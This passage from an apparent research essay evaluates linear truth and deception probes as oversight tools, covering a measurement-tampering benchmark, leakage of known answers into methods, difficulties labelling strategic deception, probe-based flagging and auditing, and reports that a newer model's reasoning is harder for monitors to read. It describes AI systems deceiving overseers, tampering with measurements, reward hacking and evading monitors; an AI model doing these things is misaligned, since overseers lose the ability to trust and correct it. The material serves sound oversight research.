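She can check part of step 3 without any answers. If the scores on the target questions all lie close together, the probe is probably detecting nothing there. A wide spread is less informative, because a rival feature could also produce it. The model might also have no common representation to find. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these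 attacks, but the program may contain no representation of them, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. They don't think language models work exactly this way, but the example shows that regular behaviour doesn't guarantee a regular internal signal.

For step 4, the kind of test question matters much more than the number. Suppose a researcher thinks her probe is equally likely to track truth or what most people believe, and that either kind of probe would get 95% of ordinary questions right. A thousand ordinary questions leave the odds at one to one, because both hypotheses predict the same results. Now suppose she adds questions that most people get wrong, and that a truth probe would get 90% of these right and a belief probe 10%. If the questions are independent, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of truth by nine, so three correct answers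 in a row raise them to 729 to one. However, she can write such questions only for rival features she has thought of.

It can be reasonable to rely on an instrument outside its tested range. People trust a thermometer somewhat above its calibrated range because they understand why the liquid expands. To trust a probe in the same way, researchers would need to explain how the model computes the feature and why answering harder questions requires the same feature. Without that explanation, support for premise 5 depends on how closely researchers can imitate the overseer's position.

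### Tests that imitate the overseer's position

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) developed a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The researcher picks a task that the model can do better than one group of people but not as well as a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has read both good research and discredited claims.

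Their own experiment was simpler and involved no probes. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from MMLU or about a story of some 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. They could question an unreliable language model in a chat, and Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts. With the model's help, participants did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone and up to 36 points better than they did unaided. These results exclude one of the five participants on each task, who knew or read too much to stand in for a non-expert. The two excluded participants scored 84% and 89% unaided, compared with 57% and 49% for the others. Excluding them is reasonable, but it probably makes the average benefit larger, since they had less room to improve.

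In a version for probes, non-experts would supply the labels, including their mistakes, and the experts' answers would be used only to score the probe. This would test whether a probe can overcome the non-experts' ignorance, but not whether it can overcome the experts', because their answers are treated as the truth. Researchers are also likely to repeat the experiment and keep the methods that score best against the experts' answers. Bowman and colleagues say the aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without such feedback, so a method's first result on a new task is better evidence than later results on a task where it has already been tested.

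Researchers who use artificial difficulty scales don't have to pay experts. Besides their scale for sums, Mallen and colleagues use Pythia language models' performance to rank questions about whether one sentence implies another. If a probe works on the hardest questions, it can handle more of the kind of difficulty that the scale measures. But a question that nobody can answer may be hard in some other way, and questions that are hard for a small language model may not be hard for a person.

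When experimenters train a model to give false answers, as in the quirky models, they know exactly when the output is false. But the planted errors follow simple rules. In the language inference task, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Smith and colleagues add that a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger may know they are wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. In the second case, the model has no hidden knowledge that the answer is false, so a probe that reports the answer as true is reading the model correctly.

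### A benchmark with a stolen diamond

Measurement tampering means making several measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test whether a probe can detect it. One dataset uses short computer programs to represent the diamond vault from the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge.

Each program starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then each take a few actions, and the program prints three measurements: whether the greatest shine in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The first four rows below are based on examples from the dataset. The last row is invented, but the dataset contains similar cases.

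| Actions | Shine | Hardness | Name | Is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The robber takes the diamond. | no | no | no | no |
| The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The protector adds a hard rock and fakes the shine and the name, and the robber takes the diamond. | yes | yes | yes | no |
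| The protector fakes the shine and the name, and the robber takes nothing. | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for actions, which never make the measurements misleading, and 76 hard ones, which may. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy templates, so their measurements give the right label. The 20,000 untrusted programs use both kinds, and in 10% of them all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. The researchers trained a small code model, Codegen 350M, to predict the measurements on all these programs, without giving it the true labels for the untrusted ones. The model was therefore not rewarded for reporting the truth, which is an advantage over the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues see the lack of this reward as a disadvantage, since the model may not know the answer as well as a capable model would.

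The researchers then tested whether probes could separate programs that really kept the diamond from those that only seemed to. Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines, and all four used the unlabelled untrusted programs as well as the trusted ones. Conflicting measurements are probably a sign of failed tampering, so for the best method the researchers trained a probe to tell programs with such measurements from trusted programs. This probe separated real successes from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

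This is a good result for a method that uses no true labels from the untrusted set, but the test is easier than it looks. The researchers removed from the test set the programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it, as in the last row of the table. These programs made up half of the generated data, and they are the ones that distinguish a detector of diamonds from a detector of tampering. The researchers reasoned that the two detectors would be equally useful, because either could be used to discourage an AI from tampering. But an overseer who wants to know whether the diamond is there can't tell from the 0.93 whether the probe detects the diamond or only tampering.

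The model may also have succeeded by recognising patterns in the artificial programs. The results hardly changed when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, so the model seems to have relied little on what it had already learned about code.

The probes did worse on the other datasets, which Roger and colleagues consider more realistic. One consists of stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive an auditor instead. A probe trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones. GPT-4 labelled these stories, so the "known" answers are another model's judgement. The dataset closest to a problem developers actually face involves deciding whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. No method beat the simplest baselines there, but the underlying model predicted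 the test results poorly, so it may not have known which programs were correct.

### How known answers leak into the method

A researcher who has the answers can let them influence the probe without training on them. The simplest case is the sign of an unsupervised probe. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues before them, choose whichever sign gives the higher score on the test. Suppose that probes with random weights have AUROCs that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Choosing the better sign for each raises their average to

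0.5 + 0.1 × √(2/π) = 0.58,

although nobody trained these probes to detect truth.

Choosing the best layer on the test set can add more. If 32 layers gave independent results with the same spread, the best of them would average about 0.71. The increase is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers give similar results. With the equivalent of eight independent layers, the best would average about 0.64. Researchers often choose the layer on a separate set of labelled questions, as *Inside-Out* (2025) does in a study of hidden factual knowledge. An overseer could do this only with questions that people can check, and Jayabahu's experiments showed that the best layer for those may be useless for questions that people can't check.

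Known answers can also influence a method through the choice of a rule. Mallen and colleagues' earliest-informative-layer rule can be applied without Bob's labels, but they proposed it partly because they had seen, using those labels, that middle layers transferred best to Bob's prompts. The problem is less serious because others had found the same pattern elsewhere. Still, the fairest test of the rule would be on new models and tasks.

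Roger and colleagues tuned their methods without the hidden labels but used those labels to choose which methods to present in the main part of the paper, so readers see the methods that happened to work. Burns and colleagues chose a prompt wording by its test accuracy in one of their experiments, which has the same effect.

Most studies report AUROC, which postpones the choice of a cut-off. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that setting one may be difficult when a detector was trained only on truthful answers to easy questions and has to accept truthful answers to hard ones as normal. Roger and colleagues set a cut-off without labels on the diamond data by modelling the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, the lower for fake successes and the upper for real ones. They chose a cut-off that should let 5% of the fakes through, and for their two best probes it let through 3.8% and 3.5%. This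 method needs enough fakes to fit the lower curve, so it would not work if only one success in ten thousand were fake.

These leaks make successes look better than they are, but they strengthen the evidence from failures, because an overseer without these advantages should expect to do worse. When Mallen and colleagues trained unsupervised probes on all contexts together, they used Alice's labels to choose the sign, and contrast-consistent search still recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on ordinary mathematical problems, and on political statements the method still matched political leaning better than factual correctness.

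### Why a failure in use may stay silent

If nobody can check an answer, nobody can notice when a probe scores it wrongly, whereas users of a failing spam filter see the unwanted messages. A probe that has switched to a rival feature can also give scores as confident as before. Canavan and colleagues use the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. An inadequate method could keep indicating that all is well until something goes badly wrong.

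Spot checks do not help much, because the overseer can only check the kinds of answers on which the probe has already passed its tests. If the probe has learned what people believe, it will also agree with her when she is mistaken. Each agreement will look like a success, so her confidence in the probe may grow as she uses it.

Some signs of failure can be detected without knowing the right answers. Two probes trained on different subjects might begin to disagree, or the activations might move outside the range seen in the tests. Roger and colleagues suggest also looking for conflicts between independent measurements. An AI that tampers with two cameras may succeed with one and fail with the other, and the conflicting footage would alert the overseer. But a probe can fail without any of these signs. Two probes may have learned the same rival feature, and if the AI tampers with both cameras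 successfully, their footage won't conflict.

### Why real deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have reliably labeled cases of a model really deceiving someone, which an overseer might otherwise use in place of artificial tests. They mean strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement alone isn't enough, since the model may be mistaken.

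One obstacle is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex rather than a plan. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one would have to see how the dog responds when its owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments with models, in which researchers change the situation and observe whether the supposed deception changes as a real plan would.

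Role-play causes a further problem, because a model that takes a test scenario for fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. In one scenario from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, the model is a secret service agent guarding a secure site, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that there had not, but added descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as though writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. It seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

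A prompt may also change what the model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters from MASK when told to stop role-playing. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere, although a researcher who compared the claim with Gemini's usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

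There are several ways around these problems, but none removes them. If the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, the label is clear, but a probe trained on such cases may detect only the words, and deception that the model doesn't write down gets labelled "honest". Researchers can train a false belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they still have to establish that it holds the belief. They can also look for deception in ordinary use, where a model's actions may reveal what it believes, but those actions usually have many other possible explanations. Smith and colleagues don't deny that a detector trained on simple deception might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently show that it does. A developer would need such evidence before responding to a detector's alarm with a costly step such as pausing deployment.

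Truth probes avoid part of the difficulty, because labelling "22 + 59 = 237" as false requires no judgement about what a model believes or intends. But tests of premise 4 need cases where the model knows the answer and outputs something else, and researchers usually infer this knowledge from the model's answers in another context. If the prompt changed the model's belief, researchers might count a probe as having failed even though there was no latent knowledge to find. The overseer would still get a wrong answer, but a better probe wouldn't help her.

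### Tests that would be more telling

The easiest way to improve these tests is to use subjects in which experts know that most people are wrong, since a few such questions can provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary ones. The evidence so far is mixed, as Armstrong and colleagues' results on common misconceptions showed. A harder test would use errors that are widespread in print and that only specialists reject, so that the model has read the mistake much more often than the correction. Even that test would not show whether the probe tracks the truth or the specialists' opinion.

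Mathematical statements can have labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion, because a program called a proof assistant can check every logical step of a proof. A researcher could record a probe's scores for statements that nobody has proved or refuted, then compare them with the results once a proof passes the check. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and the statements that get settled are likely to be easier than those that stay open. Since probes do worst on answers that take several steps to compute, a poor result might only mean that the model had no answer to find. To distinguish this from a failure of the probe, the researcher should also record the model's own answers and see whether the probe is right when they are wrong.

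Questions whose answers arrive later would let an overseer test whether a probe tracks the truth or her own beliefs, which her labels can't distinguish. She can record her answer and the probe's score today, wait for the outcome, and then look only at the questions she got wrong. On yes-or-no questions, a probe that tracks her beliefs would be wrong about nearly all of these, while one that tracks the truth would still be right about many. The outcomes also can't influence her choice of layer, sign, cut-off or prompt, because she doesn't know them yet.

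Research on forecasting already uses tests of this form. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) is whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model sees only news published up to 15 January, and the answer comes from later articles. Hiding those articles keeps the answer out of the model's forecast, but the experiment takes place after the events, so the experimenter has the answers and could still let them leak into the method. A literature search, too brief to be conclusive, found no study that tested truth probes on forecasts of real events.

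Forecasts differ from latent knowledge in that the model can't know the outcome and can at best hold a good estimate of its probability. The useful comparison is therefore between the probability that the model states and the one that the probe gives. A common measure is the squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the model states 0.3, the probe gives 0.6 and the event happens, their errors are 0.49 and 0.16. Single outcomes depend heavily on luck, so such a test has to be large. Suppose the probe's error is lower by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting this at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about

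(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 780 questions.

Tests based on planned laboratory experiments would be closer to the overseer's problem. A new compound has a melting point before anyone measures it, and a model might be able to infer it from its training data. But each label requires running an experiment.

Outcomes arrive faster when the model is an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes linear probes that use a model's activations after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns to predict how the run will end. It keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split, chooses the penalty on the weights without using test data, and compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the run's length so far. The same precautions would suit a test of truth probes. The probe would score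 a claim the agent makes early in its work, such as "this change will fix the fault", before anyone runs the program.

All these tests cover only questions that are eventually answered, and those may not be typical of the questions an overseer worries about. She would learn within minutes whether a change fixed the fault, but she might never learn whether it also added a back door, since a well-hidden one does nothing unusual until someone uses it.

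## What such probes would add to oversight

If the premises hold about as well as the experiments suggest, an overseer might have a probe with an AUROC of 0.79, the score Mallen and colleagues' best probe reached on Bob's hard questions. She could use the probe's output in place of the model's answer, have people check the answers it classifies as false, reward the model in training for answers that score well, or use the scores to audit a model before its release. A probe good enough for one of these uses may be useless for another.

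### How many false answers a probe would catch

Flagging answers for human review requires a cut-off, and an AUROC alone doesn't determine how many false answers lie beyond it. As an illustration, assume that the scores of true and false answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages lie d′ standard deviations apart. Then, as Tsatsos (2026) shows in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*,

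AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.79 gives d′ = 1.14. A cut-off that flags only 1% of true answers lies 2.33 standard deviations from their average, which is still 1.19 beyond the average false answer, so the probe catches about 12% of the false answers. With an AUROC of 0.95, d′ is 2.33. The cut-off then coincides with the average false answer, and the probe catches half of them. (Mallen and colleagues' anomaly detector scored 0.95, but it separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, not false answers from true ones.)

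If a model gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them are false, probes of different quality would catch the following numbers of false answers.

| True answers wrongly flagged | AUROC 0.79 | AUROC 0.87 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (1%) | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| 495 (5%) | 31 | 49 | 75 |
| 990 (10%) | 44 | 63 | 85 |

Even the weakest of these probes would save a reviewer time. At the 1% cut-off she checks 111 answers and finds 12 false ones, whereas 111 answers chosen at random would contain about one. But passing the probe only lowers an answer's chance of being false from 1% to 0.9%. To catch 90% of the false answers with the same number of false alarms, the probe would need an AUROC of about 0.995. These figures are rough, because real scores may have longer tails than a normal distribution, which matters a great deal at a 1% cut-off.

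The usefulness of a flag also depends on what a reviewer can do about it. If she could determine whether an answer is correct with a day's work, the probe helps her choose which answers to check, but if nobody can determine that, she can only decline to rely on the flagged answer.

### Replacing the model's answer

Overruling the model requires a far more accurate probe, because the model is usually right. Suppose the 10,000 questions have yes-or-no answers, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.79 scores both answers to each question and picks the higher. It would be wrong about 21% of the time if the two scores are as unrelated as those of a correct and an incorrect answer drawn at random. Using the probe's answers instead of the model's would then increase the number of errors from 100 to about 2,100.

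A more careful overseer would overrule the model only when the probe's score outweighs the model's record of accuracy. Because the odds that an answer is true are 99 to 1, the score must be at least 99 times as likely for a false answer as for a true one. With an AUROC of 0.79, fewer than one false answer in 3,000 would get such a score, so she would almost never overrule the model. With an AUROC of 0.95, she would correct about 21 of the false answers but make about 8 of the true ones false, leaving nearly 90 errors.

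The probe is more useful where the model is often wrong. If half the answers are false, the best cut-off is midway between the two averages, and the probes classify 72% and 88% of answers correctly. An overseer would need some other reason to expect the model to be wrong that often, as she might have when asking a censored model about a censored subject.

### Rewarding answers that score well

A probe's accuracy on an average answer is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because training favours the answers that score highest. Suppose the model writes ten answers to each question, only one of them true, and training rewards the one the probe scores highest. Under the same normal assumptions, the true answer is rewarded 39% of the time with an AUROC of 0.79 and 77% of the time with an AUROC of 0.95. Both are much better than the 10% expected by chance, but in the remaining cases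 training rewards the false answer that the probe overrates most.

Harris and colleagues argue that a capable model may ignore scattered mistakes in its feedback, because the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of the rest, but that it will learn systematic ones. A probe that partly follows popular belief makes systematic mistakes. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) also warn that training a model against a deception detector could teach it to hide its deception.

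A reward from a probe makes sense mainly when people can't check the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to get a high reward without doing the task. The cheating that emerged in training was mostly crude and visible in the output, so the probe added little. The model almost never cheated in subtler ways, so training had little subtle cheating to reinforce. The post covers one narrow experiment, and a more capable model might well behave differently.

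### Auditing a model before release

An auditor may only want to know whether a model gives more false answers on one subject than on another. She can find out by averaging the probe's scores over many answers, without a verdict on each one. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.79 and 10% of the answers on a subject are false, their average score differs by 0.114 standard deviations from the average for a subject with no false answers. Detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 1,300 answers on each subject. If only 1% are false, it takes about 120,000.

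Averaging removes random error but not bias. Scores also vary between subjects for reasons unrelated to truth, and in the larger comparison a shift of about a hundredth of a standard deviation would look like a finding. A weak probe could therefore help an auditor discover a common falsehood if she has a closely matched set of answers for comparison, but it is badly suited to finding a rare one.

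Auditors also face a new version of the model every few months. Tsatsos tested whether a probe still works on a new version, using harmful requests instead of true and false statements. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts contrast harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words.

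The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROCs, initially 0.88 to 0.93, changed by no more than 0.03. A rotation of this size should lower AUROC only slightly if the two classes form equally round clouds, because a probe that is off by an angle θ then keeps a share cos θ of their separation. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

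The cut-offs were much less reliable than the rankings, even on the original models. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe training prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. An auditor could therefore reuse an old probe to compare scores within one kind of prompt, but would need new labels before using it to flag individual prompts.

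If truth probes transferred equally well, an auditor could train one before a developer teaches the model to deny certain facts, and still use it afterward. Ying and colleagues' results on sycophancy give some reason to doubt that they do, since assistant training seemed to make the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. A probe that worked on one model might also fail on its successor if the new model represents its falsehoods differently.

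### Adding a second signal

A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 is more useful when combined with another signal that makes different mistakes. If two signals have the same d′ and independent errors, adding their scores doubles the distance between the average scores for true and false answers but multiplies the spread only by √2. The combined d′ is then 1.14 × √2 = 1.61, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. At the 1% cut-off, the pair catches 24 of the 100 false answers instead of 12. Four such signals would reach an AUROC of about 0.95.

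Shared errors remove most of this benefit. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.82 and the pair catches 16 false answers. With ρ = 0.8, the AUROC falls to 0.80 and the pair catches 13.

Tillman and Mossing trained a classifier on both a prompted probe's score and GPT-4o's preference for "Yes" over "No". It did about as well as the better of the two signals alone, as one would expect if the model computes its reply from the same information that the probe reads.

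A second model or a human reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes. But people also supply the probe's labels, so a probe that has learned their beliefs will tend to pass the same false answers they would accept. The calculation for independent errors is therefore the best case, and an overseer shouldn't rely on it without measuring how often the two signals fail together.

### Asking, prompting and fine-tuning

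The simplest alternative is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is accurate. On the censored Qwen models, this worked at least as well as a probe, but the results depended on the wording. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the models to confess to inaccuracies in their last response, instead of presenting the answer as another model's work, Qwen3-32B raised more false alarms, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

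Probes take less compute than questions because they use activations the model has already computed. Tillman and Mossing reduce the compute needed for questions by placing them after the passage, so that the model can process the passage once and then answer any number of questions about it. Ten 40-token questions about a 1,000-token passage then require processing 1,400 tokens, compared with 10,400 if each question comes with its own copy of the passage.

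Tillman and Mossing found that their probes beat direct questions on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o had to answer immediately, and they acknowledge that a model allowed to reason first might have done considerably better. They also tried an unsupervised probe that needs the same prompt as a direct question. It did no better than asking directly, so the extra work had no clear benefit.

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the question, can also produce the missing answer, whereas a probe can only give a warning. Casademunt and colleagues put 16 of a model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions into the prompt before asking about a censored subject. This method, which requires no access to activations, greatly increased honesty in much larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose ratings for accuracy and completeness had been below 30 out of 100. Unrelated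 chat examples also helped, so the method may work partly by filling the prompt until the censorship weakens, and it might do less against a falsehood with a different cause.

A separate model fine-tuned as a monitor is a stronger alternative to probes where labels are plentiful. Tillman and Mossing mention, without a formal comparison, that a much smaller model trained for content moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. But Bajwa and Poesio point out that McKenzie and colleagues' best probe for high-stakes conversations rivalled fine-tuned monitors while using up to a million times less computation. Neither comparison concerns truth, and fine-tuned monitors, like probes, need trusted labels.

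Developers can also try to remove the falsehoods through training. Harris and colleagues propose telling the model how reliable its rater is during training, then describing a perfectly reliable rater when the model is in use. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct. Training often rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, and did so more often when the prompt described a more suggestible rater. When the prompt later described a rater who wasn't suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions.

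This is encouraging because the method needs no labels for the hard cases and no internal signal. But three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree, and one-digit sums are very different from questions that nobody can check. The model also has to infer what a reliable rater would reward, so the method has its own version of the generalisation problem.

### Probes that developers already use

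Google uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect misuse rather than false answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes use the model's activations on a user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Experts can label such requests, so the developers don't face the problem of questions that nobody can answer.

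They compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 2.21 |
| The probe chosen for further tests | 0.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
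| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |

The chosen probe performs almost as well as the two best language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of it outperforms all the language models, but in their results that variant has an error of 2.50%, higher than that of either Flash or Pro.

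The plain linear probe does much worse. It averages its score over the whole prompt, and the long prompts had over 900,000 tokens on average, so a short malicious request barely changes the score. The chosen probe is no longer linear, because it first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training a simpler design on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

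The best arrangement was a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, and at another setting the cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe and Flash must therefore make somewhat different mistakes, which supports combining signals from separate models. However, the error bars overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

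A developer's requirements can be strict. The weights in the last column of the table count a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. With the same weights and normally distributed scores, a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.79 would, at its best threshold, catch only 7% of false answers and lower the weighted error by about 3% compared with having no probe. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 57% and lower the error by 41%. A developer with Google's priorities would probably not deploy the weaker probe on its own.

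*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies linear classifiers to features from sparse autoencoders to score each token for reward hacking as the model writes. Signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the output, so a monitor might be able to intervene before the model finishes. The experiments used a single benchmark, and the classifiers detect a kind of behaviour, not whether an answer is true.

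Anthropic uses internal signals mainly to study its models before release. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that sampled transcripts from training and looked for unusually strong features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This suits a weak signal because the pipeline only has to find examples worth examining, not classify every transcript correctly. An earlier Anthropic system card, from February 2026, covers tests that suppress a model's internal representation of being evaluated and then check for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy.

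### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring can reveal a plan in plain words without a truth direction, so it reduces the need for probes as long as it works.

Chain-of-thought monitoring seems to work less well on OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The model card reports a substantial decrease in how well Astra's chain of thought can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card's explanation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, is that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of this class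 could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

That conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and judged Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security rules. The decline is still a good reason to look for signals that don't depend on what a model writes. But it is not evidence that probes provide such signals, because the experiments with truth probes used older and mostly much smaller models.

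Fortune (2026) reports a related worry about Astra's architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worry less about Astra itself being opaque than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. Such a model would do more of its reasoning in its activations, where a probe might find it. But a truth probe needs a statement to score, and a model that writes out fewer steps gives an overseer fewer statements to check.
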